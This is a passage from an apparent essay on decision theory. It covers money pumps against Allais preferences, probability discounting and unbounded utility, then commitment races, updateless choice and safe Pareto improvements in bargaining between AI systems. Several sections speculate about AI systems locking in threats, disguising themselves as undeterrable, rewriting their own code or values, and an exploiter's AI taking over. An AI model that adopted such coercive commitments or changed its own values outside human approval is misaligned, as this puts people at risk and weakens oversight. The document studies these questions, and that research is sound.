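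### A pump for the Allais preferences

An agent might prefer $1 million for certain to a 10/11 chance of $5 million, but prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. This is a variant of the pattern Allais noticed. Each option in the second pair gives an 11 per cent chance of getting its counterpart in the first pair, and otherwise nothing (10/11 of 11 per cent is 10 per cent). Under the independence axiom, mixing the same 89 per cent chance of nothing into both options should not reverse the agent's preference.

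Kosonen uses a pump from Gustafsson's *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* (2020). In a version with these prizes, a machine will draw a number from 1 to 100, and the agent holds a ticket that pays $5 million if the number is 10 or lower. A trader offers to lock the ticket for $1,000, so that nobody can exchange it. If the agent refuses, the machine draws the number and the trader announces whether it is 11 or lower. If it is, he offers to exchange the ticket for $1 million.

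```
First offer: lock the ticket for $1,000?
├── Accept: 10% chance of $5m, minus $1,000
└── Refuse
    ├── Number is 12 to 100 (89%): nothing
    └── Number is 1 to 11 (11%)
        Second offer: exchange the ticket for $1m?
        ├── Accept: $1m for certain
        └── Refuse: 10/11 chance of $5m
```

The agent reasons backwards from the second offer, which it would accept because it would prefer the certain million. Refusing the first offer therefore leaves it with an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Paying $1,000 to lock the ticket gives it a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, which it prefers, so it pays.

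| Plan | Number 1 to 10 | Number 11 | Number 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | $5m | $0 | $0 |
| Refuse the first, accept the second | $1m | $1m | $0 |
| Lock the ticket | $5m − $1,000 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |

Whatever the number, the agent ends up $1,000 worse off than if it had refused both offers. The trader can raise the price of the lock until the agent would rather have the 11 per cent chance of $1 million. He charges nothing for the second exchange, because he profits from the agent's wish to prevent it.

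Yudkowsky's *Allais Malaise* argues that either of the Allais choices can be sensible on its own, but the two together are incoherent. Some commenters replied that people would maximise expected money if they faced such bets a million times, but needn't do so in a single choice. That is a fair reply to an exploit that relies on repeating the same trades, but here the machine draws one number and the agent pays once. Another commenter said that people will reasonably pay to avoid the feeling of having thrown away a guaranteed gain. If so, getting nothing after turning down a million is worse than just getting nothing, and an agent that takes this into account may be maximising expected utility after all, though an agent without such feelings is still vulnerable.

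### The same pump against discounting and risk-weighting

Now consider an agent that ignores any probability below one in a million and values a life at $5 million. It holds a ticket that will save one person if a certain event happens, and the event has a five-in-a-million chance. If it happens, the trader will offer to exchange the ticket for a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people, and the agent will accept. Before the event, though, the chance of saving the 1,000 is only one in two million, which the agent ignores. The agent therefore values the ticket at nothing unless it locks the ticket, which prevents the exchange. The locked ticket is worth $25 to the agent, so it will pay up to $25 for the lock. Kosonen shows that every version of discounting in the thesis violates independence in this way.

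Discounters are also vulnerable to a scheme that is almost a money pump. Suppose a discounter values a one-in-a-million chance of saving 1,000 people at $5,000, but a slightly smaller chance at nothing. It will then pay nearly $5,000 for an increase in probability as small as the trader likes. Kosonen finds this less worrying than the other pump, because the agent gets something for its money.

The risk-weighted agent in the earlier Allais example, with r(p) = p², is due $1 million whatever number the machine draws. If the number is 11 or lower, a trader will offer to exchange the million for a gamble that pays $5 million unless the number is 11. The agent would accept, because a 10/11 chance of $5 million scores about 1.65 and the million scores 1. Before the draw, however, planning to accept the trade is equivalent to taking the gamble that the agent ranked below the certain million in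 that example, and it scores 0.9901. If the agent's utility is linear in money up to $1 million, it will pay up to $9,900 of its guaranteed million to stop the trader from making the offer.

### Looking ahead

These agents pay because they look ahead. An agent that treats every offer as the last would see no need to lock its ticket and would keep its $1,000. But the trader can make that agent pay too by reversing the pump. He gives the agent an 11 per cent chance of $1 million, then charges it $1,000 to swap that for a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. If the number is 11 or lower, he offers the million in exchange, and the agent accepts, so it has paid $1,000 for the chance it started with.

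Kosonen describes a worse outcome for a short-sighted discounter whose threshold is just below 1 per cent. It accepts a 1 per cent chance of $10 at the risk of losing a cent. If it wins, it stakes the $10 on a 1 per cent chance of $10,000, and if it wins again, it stakes that on a 1 per cent chance of $10 million. Under its own rule it should ignore a one-in-a-million chance of $10 million, but it has accepted that chance by taking three separate gambles. A mugger could exploit it in the same way if he could divide an incredible promise into steps that were each credible enough to count.

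An agent that looks ahead avoids both traps. It refuses the first trade in the reversed pump because it knows it would only trade back, and it stops after the first of the three gambles. Looking ahead can also protect an agent with circular preferences from the dean, but not from every trader. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020) concerns pumps that work even when such an agent looks ahead. For example, the agent that ignored improbable states preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose it holds A and will get up to three offers, which end once it accepts one. The first is to pay a cent to keep A, the second is to exchange A for B, and the third is to exchange A for C. At the third offer it would take C. At the second it would therefore take B, which it prefers to C. So at the first it expects to end up with B, and it pays a cent to keep A, which it already has.

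A defender can say that the agent has lost nothing, because it was never really able to refuse all the offers: its preferences would have led it to accept a later one. Kosonen replies that this is what is wrong with the preferences, since an agent with different ones could have kept its ticket for free. The Allais agent also pays to avoid information, because once its ticket is locked, learning whether the number is 11 or lower no longer matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists turning down free information among the standard objections to theories that reject independence.

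The agent could adopt an extra rule against paying for anything it could keep for free. That would stop it from buying the lock, but the trader could raise the ticket's chance of winning very slightly with each sale. The agent would then be paying for a better ticket, which the rule allows.

### Keeping to a plan

A resolute agent plans at the start to refuse both offers and sticks to its plan, so the trader gets nothing. If the number is 11 or lower, the agent keeps its 10/11 chance of $5 million, although it would rather have the million.

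Gustafsson's arguments rely on decision-tree separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen from that point on. Imagine two agents with the same preferences, each holding a ticket with a 10/11 chance of $5 million. One planned this morning to keep its ticket, and the other has just found its ticket in the street. If someone offers each of them $1 million for the ticket, separability requires that accepting be rational for both or for neither. Gustafsson also argues that a resolute agent, which sticks to its plan, faces a dilemma. If it still prefers the million, it acts against its own preferences by refusing. If making the plan changed its preferences, it no longer has the ones it was trying to defend.

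This seems right when the agent cares only about money and odds, but sometimes the past matters. In an example from the economist Mark Machina, a mother has one treat and two children, and would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child outright. The coin favours her daughter. If only the future counts, the mother should toss again, since she still prefers a toss to giving the treat away. A sensible mother remembers that she has already tossed and gives her daughter the treat. A defender of expected utility can say that getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from getting it without one, and that the mother has maximised expected utility all along.

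*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that separability prevents agents from using what they remember of their plans. Memory would also help an agent that follows stochastic dominance alone. When there is little background uncertainty, such an agent may exchange saving one life for certain, plus a dollar, for an even chance of saving three lives, because neither option dominates the other. It may then exchange that chance for saving one life for certain without the dollar, which leaves it a dollar worse off than when it started. It can avoid this loss by remembering what it gave up and never accepting anything worse than that.

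As *On Money-Pump Arguments* points out, updateless choice is also incompatible with separability, because an updateless agent follows a policy it chose before it knew its situation. In the ten-dollar case, once the opponent has demanded $9, the responder can have $1 or nothing, and if it cares only about money, separability requires it to take the dollar. Someone who wants the responder to refuse must therefore reject separability, and then can't use Gustafsson's argument against risk-weighting or discounting. Accepting that argument means finding another defence against the demand.

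Resolute choice has much worse consequences for discounters than for agents with Allais preferences. Suppose a discounter with a threshold of one in a million will get $1 unless an event with a probability of two in a million happens. If it happens, the agent faces a 49 per cent chance of a disaster that kills a million people, and otherwise still gets the dollar. A trader promises that, if the event happens, he will offer to cancel the gamble and leave the agent with nothing. In advance, the chance of disaster is 0.98 in a million, which is below the threshold, so the agent ignores it. Refusing the offer would slightly raise the agent's chance of getting the dollar, so it plans to refuse. If the event happens, a resolute agent follows this plan and accepts a 49 per cent chance of killing a million people in return for a 51 per cent chance of a dollar.

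Kosonen concludes that discounters can't use resolute choice to escape the money pump. Even a discounter that doesn't keep to its plans would bind itself to this one if it could.

### Imaginary traders

Someone who rejects the naive rule because following it would mean paying Pascal's mugger can't dismiss the trader's machine as far-fetched, since the mugger is imaginary too. They therefore can't defend Allais preferences by replying that they will never meet such a trader, or that losing money in an imaginary series of trades doesn't make anyone irrational.

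They can, however, treat both stories as ways of revealing preferences that seem wrong in themselves. On that view, the pumps count heavily against discounting, because few people would defend the discounter's attitude to the disaster even without a trader. The pumps count less against the Allais preferences, which many people still find reasonable after seeing the tree.

### The maximiser's own pump

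If vulnerability to money pumps is a reason to reject a theory, it is also a reason to reject expected utility maximisation with unbounded utilities. McGee used an endless series of bets to show that a maximiser with unbounded utilities can be certain to lose. Gustafsson argues that agents facing infinitely many trades can avoid exploitation by reasoning backwards. However, Kosonen notes that unbounded maximisers are open to money pumps because they violate independence in the ways Russell and Isaacs found.

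If a gamble has infinitely many possible outcomes, a trader can guarantee the agent a loss with only two offers. Suppose the agent counts every happy day equally and holds a St Petersburg ticket whose prize is a number of happy days. The trader first offers to make the ticket impossible to exchange, in return for one happy day. If the agent refuses, the trader will reveal the ticket's prize and offer to swap it for a new St Petersburg ticket, which depends on a different coin and has ten days subtracted from its prize. The agent knows it would accept the swap, because it prefers the new ticket to any finite number of days. It therefore accepts the first offer, and ends up with one day fewer than if it had refused both.

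Refusing the first offer therefore leaves the agent with a St Petersburg ticket minus ten days, and accepting it leaves the agent with a St Petersburg ticket minus one day. Both have infinite expected utility, but the second is better by stochastic dominance. Because the agent reasons backwards, as Gustafsson recommends, and respects stochastic dominance, it accepts the lock and is certain to end up one day worse off than if it had refused both offers.

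The maximiser's best reply is that nobody can offer a game with infinitely many outcomes. Suppose the coin stops after 50 tosses and the ticket pays nothing if they all land tails. The ticket is then worth 50 days and its replacement is worth 40. The agent would exchange a payout of 32 days or less but keep one of 64 or more. It gains from seeing the result first, so it has no reason to buy the lock. But if Hájek and Smithson are right, an agent with unbounded utility can't ignore the infinite game merely because it is improbable.

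A bound on utility removes the problem, because an agent with bounded utility, like Cramer's player, values some of the prizes above the game and keeps one of those if it wins it. So if coherence supports any version of the rule, it supports bounded expected utility, and the naive maximiser can't use money pumps to defend paying Bostrom's mugger.

### Would exploiters turn artificial agents into maximisers?

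Some writers on AI have used money pumps to predict how advanced systems will behave. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out and rejects an argument of this kind inspired by Steve Omohundro and Yudkowsky. According to the argument, agents that violate the axioms are exploitable, and exploitable systems are less competent. Its conclusion is that advanced AI will behave as though it were maximising expected utility, because developers will work hard to make it competent.

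Nobody has found a full money pump for continuity. The nearest thing is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid some outcome whether the risk of it is 10 per cent, 1 per cent, 0.1 per cent and so on. A system that assigned infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people might behave like this. Bales doubts that this would make it easy to exploit. If a stranger promised it infinite value for £100, it would still have to compare giving him the money with other ways of seeking infinite value, and giving him the money probably wouldn't be the best.

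Competition also doesn't seem to eliminate exploitable agents. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, then the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Boards still use majority voting, presumably because traders rarely exploit these preferences or because voting has other advantages.

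Bales compares the benefits and drawbacks of satisfying the axioms more generally. A trader can run a money pump only if he knows the agent's preferences and controls the goods involved. Real exploiters more often use lies, threats, economic power or better information, and satisfying the axioms does not protect against these. Satisfying them exactly also takes a lot of computation, and developers might do better to spend the effort on teaching the system about financial markets.

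Bales concedes that access to a system's source code might make money pumps easier to use. This seems important for the procedures considered here. An opponent with a copy of an agent could find any cycle or reversal in its preferences and test offers until one worked, which would make the trader a practical problem for that agent.

The prediction would in any case rule out little behaviour. Suppose an agent pays a penny to exchange an apple for a banana, another to exchange the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. The agent may have maximised expected utility throughout, despite looking like a victim of a money pump, if it valued a banana most at the first exchange, a carrot most at the second and an apple most at the third. Any behaviour fits the theory if we may choose the utilities freely. The same freedom weakens the defence of the Allais preferences that counts regret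 as part of the outcome. To be informative, the theory must limit which differences between outcomes may matter.

Bales therefore makes a weaker prediction, that pressure against exploitation will push advanced systems towards expected utility maximisation, mainly in situations they often meet and where exploitation is a serious risk. Other critics concentrate on a single axiom. Bales reports that Elliott Thornley denies that any money pump for completeness succeeds in the case of AI, though Bales suspects that one does. *On The Independence Axiom* questions independence and calls the other three axioms relatively uncontroversial. They may be more controversial than that, since Tarsney's rule gives up completeness and Temkin rejects transitivity.

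An agent that satisfies all four axioms could still pay a mugger. If its utility is limited to a trillion lives, for example, it will buy the man in the pub his pint. Paying is not a certain loss, because the pint might save humanity. Kosonen remarks that Pascal's mugging can come arbitrarily close to exploitation without being a certain loss. An agent that gave its wallet to a thousand muggers like Bostrom's, each with an independent 10⁻¹⁶ chance of keeping his promise, would have about one chance in ten trillion of getting anything back, yet no money pump rules out this behaviour.

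The responder who takes $1 of the $10 does not suffer a certain loss either, since it ends up a dollar richer. A replacement rule that leaves an agent open to money pumps has a serious defect, especially if opponents can inspect the agent. But an agent that is immune to money pumps can still give in to every bully.

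## Does the remedy work against opponents who use it too?

A policy of refusing harsh demands protects an agent against an opponent who studies the policy and adjusts to it. But the opponent may have adopted a firm policy too, perhaps for the same reason, and if neither gives in, both can end up with nothing.

### Why it pays to commit first

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo uses "consequentialist" narrowly, for agents like the naive maximiser that ignore how their options came about. He sets aside broader definitions under which obeying the moral law counts as a consequence, because they would make everyone a consequentialist. A responder who turns down $1 out of $10 because the demand was unfair is not a consequentialist in his sense.

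Kokotajlo calls consequentialists bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they adapt to whatever incentives others have set up. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If both are consequentialists, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, so each wants to do it before the other.

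A version of the ten-dollar game shows how strong this incentive can be. Each of two agents can commit to taking $9 or stay flexible, and it must decide before it learns what the other has done. If only one commits, it gets $9 and the other settles for $1. If neither commits, they get $5 each, and if both do, they get nothing. An agent that thinks the other has committed with probability q expects to win, in dollars,

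Committing: 9 × (1 − q)

Staying flexible: 1 × q + 5 × (1 − q)

Committing is better for an agent whenever q, the probability it gives to the other agent committing, is below 80 per cent. Two agents that each put q at 50 per cent will both commit and get nothing. Accurate beliefs hardly help, because if each agent commits 80 per cent of the time and both know it, neither can gain by behaving differently, yet both commit 64 per cent of the time and they average only $1.80 each.

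Who comes first in this race depends on what each agent knows when it commits, not on the date. If Alice works out on Monday that Bob will commit to $9 on Friday, and she has not yet committed, she has already lost. An agent that can predict others can therefore lose to one too simple to do so, because the simple agent commits without hesitation and the cleverer one foresees this and gives in. Kokotajlo observes that such agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing earlier, when it knows less.

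Repeated dealings don't necessarily solve the problem. If both sides expect from the start that one of them will punish any departure from a split that favours him, the other does best to accept that split every time.

One commenter on the post suggested that a driver could wear a blindfold, since an opponent gains nothing by throwing out their steering wheel if the driver doesn't find out. Kokotajlo replied that putting on a blindfold is much like making a commitment, because a driver who can't see has to act on what they expected beforehand. If both drivers wear blindfolds and each expects the other to swerve, they still crash.

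### Commitments made in self-defence

A responder may want to commit only to protect itself, by resolving to reject any share under $5. This works only if the opponent learns of it before making his own commitment. Kokotajlo says in the discussion of his post that an agent has the same incentive to hurry whether or not the commitment is protective. It wants to commit before thinking about what others will do, so that their decisions depend on its own and not the reverse.

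When two of these defensive agents meet, they can split the money equally, whereas two that demand $9 can't agree on anything. But the defensive agents agree only if they count the same demands as bullying. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think about game theory and then alter themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. When they meet many years later, their commitments force them into a war.

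The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are two standard accounts of a fair bargain. The Nash solution maximises the product of what the two sides gain from a deal. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose that A and B are splitting $10. A values every dollar equally, and B does too up to $5 but has no use for more. If B gets b dollars and A gets the rest, the product b × (10 − b) is highest at b = 5, so the Nash solution gives them $5 each. But A could have gained at most $10 and B at most $5, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A twice as much as B, or $6.67 against $3.33. If A adopts the Kalai–Smorodinsky standard and B the Nash standard, each can sincerely believe that the other is demanding more than a fair share.

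### Yudkowsky and Dai

Yudkowsky replied in a comment on the post that commitment races occur only between agents that react foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. The agent he proposes follows the refusal rule, so an opponent gains nothing by committing early. He expected the correct version of this reasoning to cover every case. He had invented timeless decision theory, a relative of updateless choice, years earlier because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents with full knowledge of each other would have to defect in a single prisoner's dilemma. He was equally suspicious of the idea that whoever commits first gets $9, especially if it implies that the agent with less computing power should win.

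Kokotajlo largely agreed, and pointed out that Yudkowsky's responder is not a consequentialist in his own narrow sense of the word. He was more worried about which agents people would build. He thought an expert asked for a theory of rationality would probably offer causal decision theory, evidential decision theory or the game theorist's advice to choose the best response to what others do, all of which are consequentialist in that sense.

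Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. He had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and others seemed to have got stuck at roughly the same point. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game, but Dai didn't know how to build that into a decision theory, even an informal one. He thought it just as plausible that everyone would try to win the race by being as clever as they could, perhaps with some trading and cooperation.

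Yudkowsky agreed in his reply that there was a basic structural problem and said he didn't know how to resolve it. He had been describing properties a solution would need, to rule out proposals he considered naive, but he had not derived a solution from first principles. The refusal rule, like the advice to refuse Pascal's mugger, is therefore a good answer to one problem that doesn't come from a general procedure. A commenter on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* also asks for such a derivation, and another recalls Yudkowsky saying at a party that it was an open problem.

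Kokotajlo then suggested looking beyond decision theory. In a world of many agents that learn about one another and can alter themselves, most people might do better than the best simple algorithm. He proposed imagining someone wise and virtuous, removing their remaining faults and giving them time, safety and any tools they want. That person's way of deciding is also an algorithm, and it may well do better than the formal theories, since the person can use them wherever they help. But anyone building it has to specify the person's judgement, and a formal procedure was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

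### Opponents who do not adjust

The refusal rule lowers an opponent's demand only if he looks for the best response to it. Another participant in the discussion objected that the opponent may have good reason not to. If he reduces his demand whenever someone refuses, he loses bargaining power, so he may resolve never to reduce it. The responder's own argument for being firm applies equally well to the opponent.

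Kokotajlo answered that such an opponent hasn't exploited the responder, because exploiters gain something and this one doesn't. He admitted that the responder would still be very unhappy. The objector accepted the point about exploitation but added that an opponent who carries out a threat even though it leaves him worse off isn't necessarily stupid, because he may be keeping a commitment he expected to benefit from when he made it.

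An opponent can also punish the responder for its standard of fairness. Suppose he thinks $9 is his fair share, and he finds out each responder's standard before he plays. He offers $1 to those that would accept it for certain and refuses to deal with anyone else. A responder that adjusts to him will adopt his standard and take the dollar. If the responder keeps to its standard of $5, each is trying to change the other's behaviour, and it isn't clear why the opponent should be the one to give way.

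Yudkowsky answered that sufficiently intelligent agents won't play a game in which the more sophisticated player gets $9. If he met someone who did, he would refuse every offer under $9, so that no amount of sophistication could benefit the other player. His critic agreed that a superintelligent system could behave like this but asked why most such systems would. The wish not to reward sophistication is itself an idea of fairness that others may not share. A responder who acts on it also still loses the dollar it could have accepted.

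The incentive not to adjust can also lead agents to disguise themselves. A commenter on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* points out that a driver swerves to avoid a rolling boulder or an animal that can't predict what drivers will do. Refusing to swerve wouldn't deter either of them, so agents have an incentive to look like something that can't be deterred, such as a boulder.

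A responder can try to punish opponents who deliberately made themselves immovable, but then it has to estimate how many did. Suppose it meets many immovable opponents who demand $9, and a fraction s of them would have asked for only $5 if they had expected a refusal. Accepting earns the responder $1 each time, while a known policy of refusing earns an average of 5s dollars. Refusing is better only if s is more than a fifth, and s is harder to estimate when the strategic opponents are better at passing for ones who were always immovable.

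### When each side wants six dollars

The refusal rule can be expensive even when nobody is trying to exploit anyone. Suppose that each of two agents sincerely believes that its own fair share of the $10 is $6. The demander asks for $6. The responder thinks he deserves only $4, so it accepts with a probability just below 4/6. The demander therefore expects at most $4 and the responder about $2.67, and on average they lose a third of the money. The table shows how the loss grows as their claims diverge, ignoring the small extra reduction that makes high demands strictly unprofitable:

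| What each agent thinks it deserves | Chance of a deal | Demander's average | Responder's average | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0 |
| $5.50 | 81.8% | $4.50 | $3.68 | $1.82 |
| $6.00 | 66.7% | $4.00 | $2.67 | $3.33 |
| $7.00 | 42.9% | $3.00 | $1.29 | $5.71 |
| $9.00 | 11.1% | $1.00 | $0.11 | $8.89 |

The rule still does better than two firm minimums of $6, and it costs fairly little when the disagreement is small.

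The demander could ask for $4 and be sure to get it, with no loss to anyone. But by his own standard he would be rewarding a responder who claims too much, which the rule is meant to prevent. His concession would also give every responder a reason to claim $6. An agent that can choose its standard of fairness, and make the choice known, has an incentive to settle on one that favours itself before its opponents settle on theirs. So even agents that all follow the refusal rule can still race to commit first, to standards of fairness instead of demands.

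### Where each agent starts

Updateless choice might seem to avoid all this, since an updateless agent keeps to the policy that looked best on its prior and doesn't give in merely because it has learned of a commitment. But two agents may have different priors, or the same misguided one. In the game where each can commit to $9, updateless agents get the following results:

| A's prior probability that B commits | B's prior probability that A commits | A gets | B gets |
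|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| 50% | 90% | $9 | $1 |
| 90% | 90% | $5 | $5 |

Every agent in the table chooses the policy it considers best. The agents in the last row do well together only because each is wrong about the other. The agents in the first row don't benefit from discovering that they are about to clash, because neither changes its policy in response.

Kokotajlo notes that updateless agents are still bullies and cowards, but relative to their priors. They make demands of those they initially expected to give in, and they give in to the demands they initially expected others to have committed to. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) accepts that updateless choice is exactly right for an agent that only wants to maximise expected value on its prior, but argues that updateless agents probably do worse on average in complex environments. This is because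 they miscoordinate more often and because they can have trapped priors, which are starting beliefs that keep governing their policy whatever they learn.

A defender can reply that a good prior allows for its own mistakes, and that a policy can include instructions to investigate first. This helps with mistakes the agent can foresee. But a real agent's prior leaves out a great deal, particularly about other agents, and the agent eventually has to commit without having considered everything.

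Another suggestion is to keep the commitments you would have made earlier if you had been as wise then as you are now. Kokotajlo objects that these commitments depend on how much of your present wisdom you give to your imagined earlier self. If that self knows that people will threaten you whatever you do, it commits to giving in. If it knows too little, it makes commitments that now look foolish.

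### Delaying the commitment

The obvious repair, a conditional commitment such as demanding $9 unless the other side has already made an incompatible demand, may not work. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, explains why in a research agenda from April 2026. It imagines two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource, with a delay before either can verify what the other has done. Each could promise to back down if the demands clash. But each may instead lock in its demand unconditionally, because an opponent who sees the promise might exploit it by demanding more.

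A more elaborate proposal makes every commitment provisional for a fixed period, say one minute. Each agent registers its commitment publicly. Before its minute is up, it submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment. The seal prevents a new race to announce the decision first. Only the agent that registered second may make its decision depend on the other's.

In the proposal's example, Alice and Bob are playing chicken. Each loses 100 units in a crash, loses 20 by swerving, and gains 10 by driving straight on while the other swerves. Alice commits to driving straight on, and Bob does the same a second later, before he has seen her commitment. Ordinarily they would crash, but here Bob can submit a decision to withdraw if Alice doesn't, so Alice gains 10 units and Bob loses 20. A further rule lets them bargain. Both cars then stop, Bob declares Alice the braver driver, and he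 pays her one unit, which leaves her with 11 and him with −1.

The delay prevents the crash, but it still rewards the agent that commits first. In the ten-dollar game, that agent would get $9 and the other $1, instead of both getting nothing. Bob may also refuse to withdraw, to build a reputation for ruthlessness. The scheme requires all the agents to use a shared system that reliably records the order of commitments. An agent that can commit by altering its own code doesn't need the system, and according to the proposal, adoption is the hardest part.

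### Postponing thought about opponents

An agent can also delay learning about others. If it thinks for too long before committing, it may discover an opponent's commitment and give in, but if it rushes to avoid this, it may commit to something stupid. Kokotajlo suggests that it could keep thinking about everything else, including the theory of bargaining, and consider in detail what particular opponents might do only after it has found a strategy with good general properties.

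The remedy could work if most agents have the same idea early enough. It requires the agent to study bargaining in general without predicting the opponents it will meet. That may be difficult, because a good theory of bargaining is partly a theory of what other agents will do. The remedy also gives no protection from opponents who committed before the agent started.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) began from a similar idea. ASI is artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. The post originally argued that an agent can easily resist another's influence by not simulating the other until it has committed, and that two agents who both commit this way should each choose an obviously fair share, such as half.

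Within days, the post's writer had added two notes, the first expressing doubt and the second reporting a potentially fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its fair commitment, by which it yields to any opponent who became immovable without knowing about the exception. This seems harmless to the agent, because the exception can't have encouraged anyone who didn't know about it. But if agents adopt it, an opponent who commits to demanding $9 without thinking about others gets $9, so agents benefit from ignorance and the race may return. The writer still thinks the original solution might prevent a small overlap between two demands from escalating into a disaster.

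### Making the clash less costly

The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda focuses on safe Pareto improvements, an idea from a 2022 paper by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. The agents make the same demands as before but agree in advance to make any clash less destructive. They don't have to agree on what is fair, which is especially useful when their standards of fairness conflict.

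In one of the agenda's examples, two agents are negotiating over which values to give a successor. One demands a 50 per cent share and the other 80 per cent, and if they fail to agree, the second will set off a doomsday device. Each can add a clause to its strategy that applies only if they fail to agree and both have added it. Under the clause, they still struggle for control, but without doomsday devices. Neither has lowered its demand, and both prefer this outcome to one in which the device is set off.

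Another kind of improvement uses a surrogate goal. Suppose a program that runs a power station makes itself care about a worthless file as much as it cares about the station. An extortionist can now threaten the file instead. If the program gives in to this threat exactly as often as it would have given in to a threat against the station, the extortionist gains as much as before. If he carries out the threat, only the file is lost. He will prefer to threaten the file if it is slightly easier to destroy than the station. But it must not be much easier, or he will have reason to make threats more often.

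The agents also need a reason to adopt the same improvement, since each may prefer a different one. A 2024 paper by DiGiovanni and colleagues gives conditions under which agents will choose to take part and each does at least as well as if it had conceded everything the others demanded. When two agents each insist on $6 of the $10, conceding would leave either one with $4, so each gets at least that much. Under the refusal rule, the demander got about $4, but the responder averaged only $2.67.

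However, this guarantee can change what agents demand. In the game where each agent can commit to demanding $9, a clash now leaves each with at least $1, which is what a flexible agent gets from a committed one. Committing now never does worse than staying flexible, and it does better whenever the other agent is flexible. Two agents that each thought the other 90 per cent likely to commit would previously have stayed flexible and taken $5 each. Now both commit and may get as little as $1 each. The improvement is safe only if the agents bargain as though a clash were still as bad as before.

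The Center on Long-Term Risk treats this as an open problem. Agents will take part only if doing so doesn't encourage higher demands, and the Center proposes two possible tests for this in its agenda. The weaker test is that an agent's demands don't depend on whether its counterpart takes part. The stronger test is that they don't depend on the agent's prior beliefs about whether the counterpart will take part. The stronger test is hard to pass because knowing that clashes will be mild may influence many of an agent's earlier decisions.

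Timing also matters again. The agenda notes that surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has the surrogate goal will set its demands carefully, because it cares about the threats they may provoke. If it adopts the goal after fixing its demands, it will have set them when it did not yet care about the new threats. The agent does not, however, need to adopt the goal before its opponent acts.

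### Would more capable agents solve the problem?

Both sides have a reason to avoid waste, and more intelligent agents should be better at finding a way to do so. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but finds the usual arguments for this unconvincing and overconfident. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* agrees that superintelligent systems will generally manage tasks that look impossible to us, but argues that this may not hold here. More computing power would help an agent predict its opponent and carry out its policy, but it isn't obvious that it would lead an agent whose standard is $6 and one whose standard is $5 to the same number.

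Kokotajlo is fairly optimistic, partly because bullying is profitable only if enough victims give in. Suppose that a fraction m of responders reject anything under $5 and the rest accept whatever they can get. Demanding $9 earns an average of 9 × (1 − m) dollars, while demanding $5 always earns $5, so the higher demand earns less once m exceeds four ninths. Kokotajlo expects many agents to have learned or inherited a defence of this kind, since an agent would be a pure consequentialist from the start only if someone deliberately designed it that way. He also notes that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is not a major problem because governments suppress it.

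Dai was less reassured, because AI systems that learn from people or defer to them on these questions may be no better than people at handling threats. He added that exploiters today have to keep their victims alive and reasonably content, whereas a future exploiter could demand that its victims build an AI loyal to the exploiter and let that AI take over. Kokotajlo granted that systems that defer to people would do about as well as people, and said this case worried him.

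The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without anyone's help, but it doesn't consider this close to certain. Its researchers found that the models available in early 2026 were mostly poor at reasoning about the idea, even with a lot of background. People could also rule out the remedy by accident. A developer might sensibly forbid a system from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could approve the change, the system could no longer adopt a surrogate goal.

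## Would an agent adopt the replacement and keep it?

Soares and Fallenstein reject the hope that developers could leave the problem to a system that can change how it decides. An agent that keeps losing to bullies has a reason to replace the procedure responsible, but it has to judge every possible replacement by the standard it already has.

### What a maximiser would build

Suppose a naive maximiser with unbounded utility is choosing between two designs for its successor. One would pay a stranger who offers to save 10³⁰ lives for five dollars, and the other would refuse. If the maximiser gives the stranger a 10⁻²⁰ chance of delivering, it expects paying to save ten billion lives per meeting, so it prefers the design that pays. By its own standard, paying is not a fault that needs repair. If it thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that its successor will ever meet such a stranger,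 it expects the refusing design to save 10,000 fewer lives. At $5 million a life, it would spend up to $50 billion to stop anyone from installing that design.

In the ten-dollar game, the maximiser would build a successor that rejects anything under $5, at least from opponents who inspect the successor before making a demand. *The Commitment Races problem* says that such agents have strong incentives to make themselves updateless as soon as possible. But they have no such incentive to become updateless towards opponents who have already inspected them.

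### One prediction before the change and one after

Newcomb's problem shows the limits of the repair. An agent follows causal decision theory and can rewrite itself on Sunday. On Friday, a psychologist who is right 99 per cent of the time predicts whether the agent will accept $1,000 on Tuesday, and he deposits $1 million for it if he expects it to refuse. On Monday he makes another prediction, about an offer on Wednesday, with a separate $1 million at stake.

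Monday's prediction will depend on the new design, so the agent makes itself refuse on Wednesday and can expect the second million. Friday's million, however, is already in the account or it isn't. If d is the probability that it is there, the agent values its options on Tuesday at

Accepting: 1,000,000 × d + 1,000

Refusing: 1,000,000 × d
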